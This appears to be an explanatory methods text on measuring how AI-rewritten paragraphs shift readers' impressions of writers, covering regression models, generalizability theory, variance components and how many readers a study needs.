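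Comparisons suit researchers who want to ask about likeness directly. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), students read a post and two rewrites of it, then chose the rewrite that sounded more like the original writer. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers can also combine both kinds of judgement in one statistical model that allows for differences in accuracy and effort, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) does.

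### How many questions to ask

Study 1's readers answered 29 questions about each paragraph, covering the writer's political opinions, personality, emotions and demographic background as well as the quality of the writing. Twenty used a scale from 0 to 100, five had ordered categories, such as income bands, and four had unordered categories, such as gender. Each reader had ten paragraphs and gave up to 290 answers. Joos and colleagues asked seven questions about each of four posts, or 28 in all, before the questions about AI.

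A long list of questions reveals unexpected effects. A study that asked only about clarity would have reported that AI models help writers, and missed the change in how extreme the writers' politics seem. But readers get tired, and someone who has just rated a writer as articulate may let that opinion influence the next ten answers. One remedy is to split the list so that each reader answers only ten questions. This requires about three times as many readers to get the same number of ratings per question, and makes it harder to study how one person's answers to different questions are related.

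Some of the questions are about things, like the writer's income, that a paragraph on vaccination barely reveals. Joos and colleagues offered "don't know" as well as a neutral midpoint in their main questions, because being undecided differs from being unable to judge. The "don't know" option keeps pure guesses out of the data, but those guesses matter if readers in real life act on them.

Röttger and colleagues checked for speeders, who answer too fast to have read the text, and straightliners, who give the same answer to one question after another. Other studies add attention checks, such as an item that tells the reader to select "strongly disagree". Careless answers usually make a distortion look smaller and seldom create a false one. If one reader in ten ignores the text, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 9, because that reader's ratings average the same for both kinds of text.

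Fatigue and order are harder to rule out, because a reader's view of the eighth paragraph may depend on the seven before it. The researchers repeated their analysis using only the first paragraph each reader rated, and the distortions kept the same direction. This rules out fatigue as the source of the effects, although their size could still depend on what else people had read.

### From ratings to an average marginal effect

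The obvious calculation is to subtract the average rating of the own texts from the average rating of the AI texts. But a generous reader's ten ratings will all tend to be high, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. A mixed-effects regression takes account of this by estimating an adjustment for each reader alongside the effect of AI. In its simplest form:

rating = baseline + b × AI + reader's adjustment + remaining error

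Here AI equals 1 for an AI text and 0 for a person's own text, so b is the average distortion in points. Statisticians call the adjustments random effects because the model treats the readers as a random draw from a larger population.

Röttger and colleagues used a version called beta regression for the 0–100 scales, because a straight-line equation can predict impossible ratings such as 104. Beta regression adds the effect of AI, b, to the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the expected rating divided by 100. The same b therefore moves ratings in the middle of the scale further than ratings near the ends. If b is 0.6, an expected rating of 50 rises to 64.6, while one of 80 rises only to 87.9.

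To get back to a single number in points, the researchers predict each rating twice, once as if the text were an AI text and once as if it were an own text, and average the differences. The result is the *average marginal effect*. For the two ratings above, it would be (14.6 + 7.9)/2, or about 11 points.

The regressions adjusted for readers but not for writers or propositions, because the fitting procedure did not reliably reach a solution when those were added. Ten ratings of one paragraph therefore count almost as if they came from ten different paragraphs, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. This hardly matters for most effects. If measured distortion varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over the 3,795 cases in the main analysis has a standard error of 20/√3,795, or about 0.3 points. An effect of 4.5 points is many times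 larger than that, but an effect of 0.7 points is only about twice the standard error, which is weak evidence when a study tests 29 attributes. Joos and colleagues had only 54 posts and adjusted for both readers and posts.

### What Study 1 found

AI changed readers' impressions on all 29 attributes, and every change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. But each attribute had about 100,000 ratings, so even a trivial difference could be significant, and the sizes of the changes are more informative. The table shows some of the average marginal effects in points.

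| How the text or writer seemed | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Relevant | +8.7 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing her view | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

For education, which has ordered categories, the odds ratio is 5.3. This means the odds of a reader placing the writer above any given level are 5.3 times as high with the AI text as with the writer's own text. The share of readers who do so rises by a smaller factor. For example, if a reader has a 40% chance of placing a writer above a certain level from the writer's own text, the odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Multiplying by 5.3 gives odds of 3.5, which is a 78% chance with the AI text. The odds ratios were 4.4 for income and 4.1 for seeming to be a native English speaker, but only 1.1 for seeming to be White.

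AI also made writers seem more alike. Ratings varied significantly less between AI texts than between writers' own texts on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5, apparently because AI raised ratings most for the writers who had seemed least confident. Writers at the 10th percentile of confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained 2.6.

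Part of that contrast may be due to regression to the mean. With about ten readers per paragraph, some of the texts people wrote themselves score low because they got harsh readers by chance, and the same writer's AI text would probably get kinder ones. If the reliability of the scores were 0.8, a self-written text 30 points below average would score, on average, 6 points higher with new readers, even without AI. Regression to the mean does not explain the drop in the standard deviation, because chance differences between readers spread out the ratings of both kinds of text. The evidence for the narrowing is therefore stronger than the evidence for the figure of 18.3.

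The size of the distortions depended heavily on the model's input. The average absolute effect across the twenty 0–100 scales was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had her bullet points. When it had her full paragraph, the effect was 6.0 points if it was told to improve the text and 4.8 if it was told to rewrite it. A large effect is unsurprising when the model has only a rating such as "72 out of 100", because it has to invent the reasons and the tone. The effect that remained when the model had a finished text, about half as large, is more striking.

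The overall figures average over a mix of inputs that the researchers chose. If most people use AI models to polish their own drafts, the typical distortion in daily life would be closer to 5 points than 9. The choice of model mattered much less than the type of input, with overall averages of 8.8 for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT.

### Other kinds of writing and newer models

All of these results come from UK participants writing political opinions for strangers, with little at stake. People may edit more carefully when a job depends on the text, and an employer can also judge them by a CV and an interview. Political paragraphs also give AI models unusual room to change how extreme someone sounds. A model would have less room to do this in a message to a landlord, though it could still change how educated the tenant seems.

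Newer models have since replaced the three used in Study 1. Röttger and colleagues repeated the comparison with new writers in the winter of 2025–26 and again found that AI made people seem more extreme, this time by 7.4 points when the models worked from bullet points. But they used the same three models, so the repeat supports the method more than it shows how newer models behave.

The LinkedIn study by Joos and colleagues comes closest to a repetition with a newer model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, alter each of six posts from before 2020 using four different prompts. On average, the 214 readers rated the altered posts about as trustworthy and transparent as the originals. But ratings varied by prompt, and rose most with the prompt to add an idea that the author had never expressed.

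This null result does not contradict Study 1. The two studies share hardly any attributes, and LinkedIn authors probably write more polished prose, which leaves less for a model to improve. The original authors did not see, edit or approve the altered posts. Six original posts are too few to show whether the average effect would be the same for other posts.

Work by Liao and colleagues suggests that the direction of a distortion can change with the model and the request. They found that GPT-5.5 and later GPT versions, when asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, often add qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supports. GPT-6 Astra added the most, while the Claude models added almost none. When asked only to polish the text, no model added more than the paragraphs' authors had. The four PhD students rated the authors' certainty at 4.35 out of 5 when they read paragraphs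 GPT-6 Astra had polished, and at 3.38 when they read those it had revised to answer a reviewer's concerns. In Study 1, by contrast, AI had made writers seem more confident.

With only four readers, that drop may not hold for a wider audience. The students also did not rate the authors' own paragraphs, so the drop is a difference between two AI texts. If polishing alone makes authors sound surer than they did in their own paragraphs, the cautious version could be closer to the original than the polished one.

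## Separating texts and readers as sources of variation

Two panels of five readers gave the resident's AI text average confidence ratings of 70 and 57. The first panel may have included more people who rate everything highly. Some of its members may have found this text especially forceful, perhaps because they live on a busy road. Others may have dragged the slider further than they would have a day later. The basic reliability formula combines these causes into one figure for disagreement between readers. Generalizability theory separates them because they affect results differently. A generous reader who rates both of the resident's texts raises both scores and leaves the distortion unchanged, but a slip of the slider on one text changes it.

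The American psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser published the first article on it in 1963, and Shavelson and Webb (1981) wrote their review, *Generalizability Theory*, to commemorate that article. According to *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020), most researchers date the theory from a 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam.

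Cronbach is better known for coefficient alpha, a measure of reliability that researchers can calculate from a single session. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* gives the example of someone who wants to know whether scores would hold up on another day but reports alpha from one session. This leaves out day-to-day variation and so probably overestimates reliability. In generalizability theory, researchers first decide, depending on their purpose, what may vary when they repeat the measurement, such as the readers or the day. They call each of these a *facet* and estimate how much variation it causes.

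### The parts of a rating

In the simplest design, every reader rates every text once on one attribute. Each rating is then a sum:

rating = grand mean + text effect + reader effect + remainder

The grand mean is the average rating over all texts and readers. The text effect is the difference between one text's average rating and the grand mean, and the reader effect is the difference between one reader's average rating and the grand mean. The remainder is the part of a rating that these three don't explain.

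Suppose the grand mean for confidence is 60. The resident's own text averages 55 across readers, so its text effect is −5. One reader usually answers 8 points higher than other people, so his reader effect is +8. Together these predict a rating of 60 − 5 + 8 = 63, but he answers 75, which leaves a remainder of +12. This could be a *text-by-reader effect*, a lasting reaction of one reader to one text. For example, he may take her plain style as a sign of confidence and would answer 75 again next week. The 12 points could also be residual error because he was careless, and a single rating cannot distinguish the two.

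If the effects are independent of one another, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings. Each of these variances is a *variance component*. The following figures are invented, for ratings on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 100 | 25% |
| Readers | 80 | 20% |
| Text-by-reader and residual | 220 | 55% |
| Total | 400 | 100% |

### Why some readers have to rate a text twice

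Researchers can work out the variance components from the covariance of two ratings. The covariance measures how much the ratings rise and fall together, and it equals the variance of the effects they share.

| Pair of ratings | Effects in common | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Same text, different readers | text | 100 |
| Different texts, same reader | reader | 80 |
| Same text, same reader, two occasions | text, reader and text-by-reader | 300 |

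Any study in which readers rate several of the same texts provides the pairs in the top two rows. The bottom row requires readers to rate the same text twice. If the covariance in that row is 300, the text-by-reader variance is 300 − 100 − 80 = 120. The remaining 100 of the 220 is residual error, since it did not recur when the same reader rated the same text again.

The timing of the second rating affects the result. A reader who remembers answering 75 may repeat it to be consistent, which makes a careless rating look like a lasting reaction. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues add in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception* that people may see someone differently just because that person has become familiar. Waiting a few weeks weakens the memory but gives readers time to change their minds, and those changes then count as error.

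### When each text has its own readers

If each text has a separate panel and each reader rates only one text, researchers cannot tell whether a high rating came from a generous reader or from an ordinary reader who found that text unusually confident. They can estimate only the text variance of 100 and a combined variance of 80 + 220 = 300 for disagreement between readers of the same text. The basic reliability formula divides this 300 by the number of readers.

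Study 1 by Röttger and colleagues falls between the two designs. Each reader rated ten of the 10,008 paragraphs, so the ratings cover only about one in a thousand possible pairings of reader and paragraph. That is still enough to separate differences between readers from differences between texts. Someone who rates ten randomly chosen paragraphs well above the ratings other readers gave them is probably a generous rater, and the analysis can allow for this. However, the analysis cannot separate a reader's lasting reaction to a particular paragraph from residual error, because readers rated each of their paragraphs only once.

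About five months later, 1,469 of these readers rated new paragraphs for Study 3. Comparing their two sets of ratings could show whether generous readers stay generous, but not whether they keep the same opinion of a particular paragraph.

### Ranking texts and scoring them

How much the reader effects matter depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. If one reader rates texts A and B, his reader effect is in both ratings and disappears from the difference:

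rating of A − rating of B = (text effect of A − text effect of B) + (remainder of A − remainder of B)

His generosity therefore cannot change his ranking, and only the remainder counts as error. The *generalizability coefficient* is the reliability of such a ranking. For a single reader:

generalizability = V(texts) / (V(texts) + V(remainder)) = 100 / (100 + 220) = 0.31

It also has a concrete meaning. If two readers rated the same large set of texts, their ratings would correlate at about 0.31.

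To conclude that the resident's text scores 70 out of 100, the researcher has to count the reader's generosity as error too, because a stricter reader would have given the same text a lower score. The *dependability coefficient* includes it:

dependability = V(texts) / (V(texts) + V(readers) + V(remainder)) = 100 / (100 + 80 + 220) = 0.25

A councillor's assistant who sorts all the comments from least to most confident needs the generalizability coefficient. A researcher who compares readers' ratings with the resident's own rating of 80 needs the dependability coefficient, because accuracy error depends on the actual scores. Anyone who gives different texts to different readers also needs the dependability coefficient, even just to rank the texts, because a text can then rank highest because its reader was generous. Both coefficients rise when researchers average over more readers.

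Neither coefficient reflects a mistake that all readers share, because it shifts the grand mean and leaves the components as they are.

### Writers, topics, AI versions and occasions

A text effect can itself have several causes. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2025) analyses an example in which people write essays on several prompts and raters mark them. The variance of the scores has seven components: one each for people, prompts and raters, one for each pair of these, and one for the combination of all three. The last component also contains every source of error that the design leaves out.

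*Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (National Council on Measurement in Education, 2025) works through a similar case with three tasks and two raters. After averaging over tasks and raters, the variance between people is 0.25. Three components add error to the ranking of people: person-by-task (0.05), person-by-rater (0.02) and the residual (0.02). They total 0.09, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.34 = 0.74. Differences in task difficulty (0.02) and rater severity (0.01) raise the error for absolute scores to 0.12, which gives a dependability coefficient of 0.68. The largest source of error is the choice of tasks, which a study of raters alone would have missed.

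In a study of AI text, the people are writers, the tasks are topics and the raters are readers. The writer component is large if some people sound hesitant whatever they write about. The topic component is large if everyone sounds surer about hospitals than about bus routes. The writer-by-topic component reflects cases like that of the resident, who may be unsure about the road closure but have firm views on schools.

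Whether the writer-by-topic component counts as error depends on the claim. Suppose its variance is 30, the writer variance is 60 and each person writes about the same three topics. If the topics are a sample from politics in general, a different three would have given somewhat different results, so 30/3 = 10 counts as error. But a council that cares only about those three topics can treat them as fixed. The 10 then counts as part of the variance from real differences between writers, which rises from 60 to 70, under the rule in the course notes *Generalizability Theory*.

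The AI version is also fixed, because researchers want to compare AI texts with people's own texts in particular. The average difference between the versions is the average distortion. To find out whose impression changed most, however, researchers need to know how much distortion varies from writer to writer. Suppose that 60 of the 100 points of text variance come from what a writer's two texts on a topic have in common, and 40 from what is specific to each version. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the common part and leaves 40 + 40 = 80 points of real variation in distortion. The errors do not cancel in this way. If one reader rates both texts, the remainders contribute 220 + 220 = 440, and

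reliability of one writer's distortion = 80 / (80 + 440) = 0.15

If a different reader rates each text, the two reader effects add another 160 and the reliability falls to 80/680 = 0.12. A single reader's reliability is 0.31 for ranking texts but only about half that for ranking writers by distortion. In practice, a reader who rates both texts may do a little better than 0.15, because some of his reactions, such as a dislike of anyone who favours road closures, will affect both ratings equally.

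Ratings may vary by occasion, because a reader's mood and how sure the resident sounds can both change from day to day. If she writes only one text herself, the effect of the day can't be separated from the effect of the text. This doesn't matter for a claim about that one text, but if the claim is about how she generally comes across in writing, some of the text variance is error and both coefficients are too high.

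### Estimating the components with a mixed model

Researchers usually estimate the components with a mixed-effects regression. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical program R, the model for a study with repeated ratings is a single line:

rating ~ 1 + (1 | text) + (1 | reader) + (1 | text:reader)

The first 1 is the grand mean. Each bracket adds a set of random effects. The software estimates the variance of each set and of the residual error by searching for the values that make the observed ratings most probable. Without repeated ratings, the researcher has to drop the last bracket, and the text-by-reader variance becomes part of the residual.

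The variance of the texts' average ratings is simpler to calculate, but it overstates the variance due to the texts because each average also depends on which readers the text happened to get. With ten separate readers per text, the averages in the invented case would have a variance of 100 + 300/10 = 130, of which the texts account for only 100.

If the data contain both people's own texts and AI texts, the model also needs a fixed effect for AI. Suppose AI makes every writer seem 15 points more confident and half of the texts are AI texts. This difference shifts each text 7.5 points up or down from the midpoint between the two sources. A model without the fixed effect would add about 7.5² = 56 to the text variance, and the texts would seem easier to tell apart only because they came from two sources.

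The variance components also depend on the scale. In the beta regressions of Röttger and colleagues, for example, the random-effect variances are on the log-odds scale rather than in points. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* warns that nonlinear conversion between scales can change reliability figures markedly. A researcher who reports distortion in points should therefore estimate the components in points too.

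In one version of these regressions, Röttger and colleagues included random effects for writers and propositions as well as readers. The reader effects, which reflect readers' general habits, explained more variance than the writer and proposition effects, and adding the latter two left the estimated effects of AI essentially unchanged. This doesn't show that readers matter more than texts, because the model had no separate effect for each paragraph, and a writer's six paragraphs, three of them by AI models, may leave quite different impressions.

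### What studies of faces and voices have found

Most of the evidence on the size of these components comes from people judging faces and voices. One experiment on beauty tested whether the method gives sensible answers, using 50 faces, 50 computer-generated objects and 50 patterns of randomly coloured squares. Each of the 124 participants rated one of the three sets twice. The table gives the average correlations.

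| | Same person, two ratings | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Objects | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| Random patterns | 0.07 | −0.002 |

People had stable opinions about the objects but did not share them, and they had hardly any stable opinions about the patterns. In line with this, the variance component for the things rated was sizeable for faces but close to zero for objects and patterns. The interaction between person and thing rated was substantial for faces and objects but not for patterns. Ratings of the patterns still produced reader variance, because some people gave higher ratings than others even when they were nearly guessing. A large reader component is therefore not evidence that readers have real opinions.

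In simulations from the same research, at least 60 raters and 30 stimuli (the things people rate) generally gave reasonably precise estimates. With only ten stimuli, even 100 raters did no better than 20 raters with 20 stimuli. These numbers are for estimating the components, which is harder than estimating an average rating.

Hehman and colleagues analysed about 700,000 trait ratings of some 3,000 real and computer-generated faces. They grouped most of the traits into three dimensions: trustworthiness, dominance, and youth and attractiveness. Averaged across these dimensions, differences between raters accounted for 22.8% of the variance and differences between faces for 17.7%. The rest combined residual error with the interaction between rater and face. The researchers could not separate the two because most people had rated each face only once, so they asked 211 new people to rate 50 faces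 twice. The interaction accounted for between 32.1% of the variance (trustworthiness) and 39.5% (dominance), so much of the variance previously grouped with error came from individual raters' lasting reactions to particular faces.

Hester, Xie and Hehman (2021), in *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, analyzed an even larger dataset of 2.6 million ratings of 120 faces by 11,481 people in 45 countries. Each person rated every face twice on one of 13 traits. Differences between individual raters again mattered most. Countries and world regions accounted for only 3.2% of the variance, including differences in how people from different places reacted to particular faces.

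| Share of variance | Raters | Faces or texts | Interaction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hehman and colleagues, three dimensions | 22.8% | 17.7% | 59.5% with residual | – |
| Hester and colleagues, 13 traits | 29.1% | 10.0% | 15.6% | 42.1% |
| Invented case | 20% | 25% | 30% | 25% |

Dependability for a single rater is the share of variance due to the faces, so it would be about 0.18 in the first study and 0.10 in the second. The invented case, at 0.25, is therefore somewhat optimistic compared with these studies of faces.

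Individual traits vary widely around these averages. In the data of Hehman and colleagues, the share due to faces ranged from 6.2% to 70.6%. People largely agreed on visible qualities, such as how youthful a face was, and agreed least on how creative the person was. Another 132 people said how easy it would be to judge each trait from a face, and their answers correlated at 0.62 with the share due to faces. Researchers planning a study of texts could ask a similar question about each attribute before paying for thousands of ratings.

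*Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (Lavan and Sutherland, 2024) found a similar pattern for voices. In the first experiment, German speakers heard 84 people say "Guten Morgen" and rated each recording twice. For gender, age and health, differences between the voices accounted for more variance than listeners' lasting personal reactions. For attractiveness, dominance, competence, trustworthiness and friendliness, the two were about equal. Listeners were also less consistent across their two ratings than people who rated faces.

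The second experiment used short clips from interviews, so the speakers said different things. Personal reactions mattered more for every trait than in the first experiment, perhaps because natural speech gave listeners more to react to. The share of variance due to differences between voices fell for age and health. Lavan and Sutherland attribute this drop to the speakers' narrower age range, from their twenties to forties instead of their twenties to sixties.

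The same thing can happen when AI makes writers seem more alike, as it did in Study 1. Suppose AI halved the text variance in the invented case from 100 to 50 and left the other components unchanged. The generalizability coefficient for a single reader would drop from 0.31 to 50/270 = 0.19, and dependability from 0.25 to 50/350 = 0.14. Both would drop because the texts differed less, even if readers were just as careful as before. Researchers should therefore estimate text variance separately for AI texts and people's own writing, because a coefficient based on people's own writing will overstate how well readers can tell AI texts apart.

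It is uncertain how far the figures for faces and voices apply to writing. Unlike a face, a paragraph can state the writer's opinion outright, so readers may agree about political stance as much as they agree about age. Friendliness and openness require more guesswork, so agreement about them may be closer to that for the inferred traits. The small effect of country is the finding least likely to apply to writing. The faces had neutral expressions and needed no translation, whereas a paragraph about council tax will mean more to a reader in Britain than to one in Peru.

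### Shared and private taste

Ratings can vary between readers because they are careless or because they really see a text differently. In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp proposed an index for the second kind of variation while studying how far people agree about facial attractiveness. Applied to texts, it is

private share = V(text-by-reader) / (V(text-by-reader) + V(texts))

The index is 0 if readers' lasting opinions differ only in overall generosity, and 1 if they have nothing in common. Above 0.5, private taste outweighs shared taste. The index excludes residual error, such as a slip of the slider, because it doesn't reflect taste. In the invented example, the index is 120/220 = 0.55. For youth and attractiveness, Hehman and colleagues attribute 34.1% of the variance to the interaction and 31.6% to the faces, which gives 0.52. The average figures from Hester and colleagues give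 15.6/25.6 = 0.61.

Small differences between such values mean little. In one study, people rated the beauty of faces ten times, and the index calculated from only two of the rounds ranged from 0.39 to 0.62, depending on which two the researchers used.

Hönekopp's second version of the index also counts the reader variance as private, which raises it to 200/300 = 0.67 in the invented case and to 0.82 for the data of Hester and colleagues. The choice between versions depends on why some readers give higher ratings. If a reader really thinks most people are confident, his high ratings are part of his opinion and he may act on them, but not if he just prefers the right-hand side of the slider. Lavan and Sutherland leave the reader variance out because ratings alone cannot show which reason applies, and they note that leaving it out probably understates the role of private taste.

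Because readers differ in private taste, the average impression is a limited guide to any one reader's impression. In the invented case, readers' lasting opinions of a single text have a variance of 80 + 120 = 200, which is a standard deviation of about 14 points. The resident's own text averages 55. If opinions follow a bell curve, about a third of readers would consistently rate her confidence below 41 or above 69, and the councillor who decides on the road closure could be one of them. An AI text might also keep the average at 55 while removing the phrases that readers disagreed about. Her distortion would then be zero, even though many readers would see her differently.

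## Deciding how many readers and texts are needed

Once researchers have estimated the variance components, they can predict how reliable a study would be with different numbers of readers and texts. This calculation is called a *decision study*. It works because averaging over n independent readers divides the variance of their errors by n and leaves the text variance unchanged.

In the invented case, where the components are 100 for texts, 80 for readers and 220 for the remainder, separate readers for each text give

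dependability = 100 / (100 + 300/n)

Ten readers per text give a dependability of 100/130 = 0.77, and five give 100/160 = 0.63. Röttger and colleagues had about ten readers per paragraph in Study 1 and about five in Study 3, which tested ways to reduce distortion. Solving the formula for the number of readers shows that a dependability of 0.8 takes 12 readers per text, 0.9 takes 27 and 0.95 takes 57, so each further gain requires more additional readers than the last.

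These predictions hold only for texts and readers like those used to estimate the variance components. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) points out that dependability is a property of the design and the population, not of the instrument alone. If AI texts have half the text variance of people's own writing, ten readers per text give a coefficient of 50/80 = 0.63 instead of 0.77. A small pilot with the intended texts is therefore worth the money. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect ratings of words, suggests starting with 12 raters and calculating the reliability of their ratings.

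### Why a high alpha can hide disagreement

When every reader rates every text, researchers often report coefficient alpha for the panel's average. If the readers' ratings vary by similar amounts, alpha depends only on the number of readers, n, and the average correlation between two of them, r:

alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0.2, one reader's ratings account for only 4% of the variation in another's, but alpha is still 0.71 for 10 readers, 0.83 for 20 and 0.96 for 100. The guide to rating words advises that 10 to 20 raters are usually enough, because the correlation between raters tends to be at least 0.2.

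That is sound advice for anyone who needs a stable average. But an alpha of 0.96 does not mean that readers agree with one another. Tucaković and colleagues found a reliability of 0.99 with 215 readers, and an average correlation of about 0.3 between readers would be enough to produce it. A councillor who reads the resident's comment is a single reader, so researchers should report the coefficient for a single reader next to the one for the panel.

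Averaging over texts can hide disagreement too. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pairs of professional translators ranked machine translation systems in the same order, based on the errors each translator marked. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On single documents, tau averaged 0.40 for translations into German and 0.29 for translations into Chinese. Over all the documents that both translators had marked, it was 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. Translators into Chinese agreed less than translators into German on single documents but more over all documents, so neither kind of agreement is a good guide to the other.

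### The reliability of a distortion

The same method can predict the reliability of one writer's distortion with larger panels. Suppose that average impressions have a variance of 100 for people's own texts and 100 for AI texts, and that the two correlate at 0.7, slightly more than in the earlier example. The true distortions, meaning the differences between average impressions, then have a variance of

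100 + 100 − 2 × 0.7 × 100 = 60

The errors of the two separate panels add up to 300/n + 300/n, so

reliability of one writer's distortion = 60 / (60 + 600/n)

| Readers per text | Dependability of one text's score | Reliability of one writer's distortion | Standard error of that distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 11.0 points |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 5.5 points |
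| 40 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 2.4 points |

A single text's score reaches 0.8 with 12 readers, while a distortion needs 40 readers for each of the two texts.

Reliability here can be low even when the ratings are good, if the distortion varies little between writers. If the AI model preserved the differences between writers better, so that the two sets of impressions correlated at 0.9, the true distortions would have a variance of only 20, and ten readers per text would give a reliability of 0.25. If the model added exactly 15 points to everyone's perceived confidence, the distortions would not differ at all and the reliability would be zero, but the study could still estimate the 15-point shift very precisely.

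If the same ten readers rate both texts, the error variance falls from 600/10 to 440/10 and the reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.58. Riley and colleagues strongly recommend an equivalent design for translation, in which one translator marks every system's version of a document. In a study of impressions, the gain is probably too small to justify letting readers see what the AI model changed.

### Claims about one writer and claims about the average

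With ten readers per text, the resident's distortion of +15 has a standard error of 7.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 7.7, or roughly 0 to 30, so the AI text may have hardly changed how she comes across or may have changed it by twice the estimate.

The average over the 3,795 pairs in Study 1's main analysis is far more precise. With the invented components, measured distortions have a variance of 60 + 60 = 120, which is a standard deviation of 11 points, and the average has a standard error of 11/√3,795, or about 0.2 points. (The figure of 0.3 given earlier assumed a standard deviation of 20.)

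This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but they come from no more than 1,501 writers and 100 propositions. Suppose AI distorts opinions more on some propositions than on others, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the 100 propositions are meant to represent political propositions in general, the choice of propositions adds a standard error of 3/√100 = 0.3 points. The total standard error is then about 0.35 points, and hiring more readers would barely reduce it.

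Ratings by the same reader are not independent either. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring this. They simulated comparisons between two AI models using 350 conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, one comparison had a p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) of 0.019 when the simulation ignored who gave each rating, and 0.045 when it took this into account. In another dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result on the same measure from 500 to 2,500. Study 1's adjustment for readers removes much of this problem.

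The precision a study needs depends on its use. A developer auditing a model wants to know its average distortion, and two readers per text can be enough for that. With 400 pairs, the standard error is √((60 + 300)/400), or about 0.9 points. This is small enough to detect an average distortion of 5 points but too large to distinguish two models that differ by 1 point.

A tool that warns the resident about her own paragraph needs many more readers. Estimating her distortion to within 5 points either way would take more than 90 readers per text, and she would have to wait for all of them. If only ten are available, the best guess combines her result with everyone else's. Suppose her result is +15, the average distortion is +8, and the reliability is 0.5. Her estimate is then 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 8 = 11.5 points. Half of the weight is on the average, so a warning should include what AI usually does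 as well as what it seems to have done to her.

Developers can usually use few readers per text when labeling texts to train a reward model, because the model fits thousands of texts at once and errors in individual labels partly cancel. They need more readers for each test text, because noisy ratings make good predictions look bad. According to the guide to rating words, if human ratings have a reliability of 0.8, no set of predictions can be expected to correlate with them above √0.8 ≈ 0.89. In the invented case with ten readers, a model that predicted every average impression perfectly would still appear to be wrong by 4.4 points on average.

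### Distortion that is only noise

Positive and negative errors cancel when distortions are averaged, but not when their absolute values are averaged. Suppose an AI model changes nothing, so every true distortion is zero. With ten readers per text, the measured distortions would still have a standard deviation of 7.7 points. On a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average absolute distortion would be 0.8 × 7.7, or about 6 points. A researcher could then report that the model changed the typical writer's perceived confidence by 6 points when it had no effect on anyone. With five readers per text, the figure would be almost 9 points.

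The averages of just under 9 points in Study 1 do not have this fault, because Röttger and colleagues averaged thousands of ratings for each attribute before taking absolute values. But for Studies 4 and 5, which tested effects on trust and persuasion, they needed a figure for each pair, so they averaged each pair's absolute distortions over 20 attributes. They then chose the 200 pairs with the highest averages and the 200 with the lowest. Noisy ratings will have put some pairs in the highest group, so the true difference between the two groups is probably smaller than the measured one.

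Squared distortions are easier to correct than absolute ones, because their measured average exceeds the true average by the error variance. If measured distortions have an average square of 120 with ten readers per text, subtracting the error variance of 600/10 = 60 leaves 60. The typical distortion, taken as the square root, is then 7.7 points instead of 11.

Noise also exaggerates how much AI helps the people who come across worst, because of regression to the mean. If dependability is 0.77, a new panel would on average move a low or high score 23% of the way to the mean.

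In Study 1, this could account for about half of the 15.7-point gap between the gains in perceived confidence at the 10th percentile (18.3 points) and the 90th (2.6 points). If the reported standard deviation of 24.1 for people's own texts is the spread of single ratings, and texts account for a quarter of the variance, as in the invented case, then averages of ten ratings would have a standard deviation of about 13.7. The 10th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, or about 18 points, and noise would account for 23% of that, or 4 points. Without the noise, the gains would be roughly 14 and 7 points. If texts accounted for only a tenth of the variance, as faces did on average in the study by Hester and colleagues, the gains would be about 12 and 9.

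On these assumptions, the least confident writers still gain more, but the difference is much smaller than the published figures suggest. The scale's upper limit may explain some of the remaining difference, because a writer who already scores 90 can gain at most 10 points.

The correction for regression to the mean applies only when comparing the same writers' ratings from one text to the other. Comparing the 10th percentile of all ratings of people's own texts with the 10th percentile for AI texts involves no regression to the mean, but it doesn't show which writers gained, because the lowest-rated writers may differ between the two groups of texts.

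With ten readers per text, researchers can avoid the problem by splitting the readers of each person's own text into two groups of five. They use the first group's ratings to identify the least confident writers and the second group's to measure how much those writers gained. The harshness of the first group then doesn't affect the measured gain.

### A decision study of human and AI scorers

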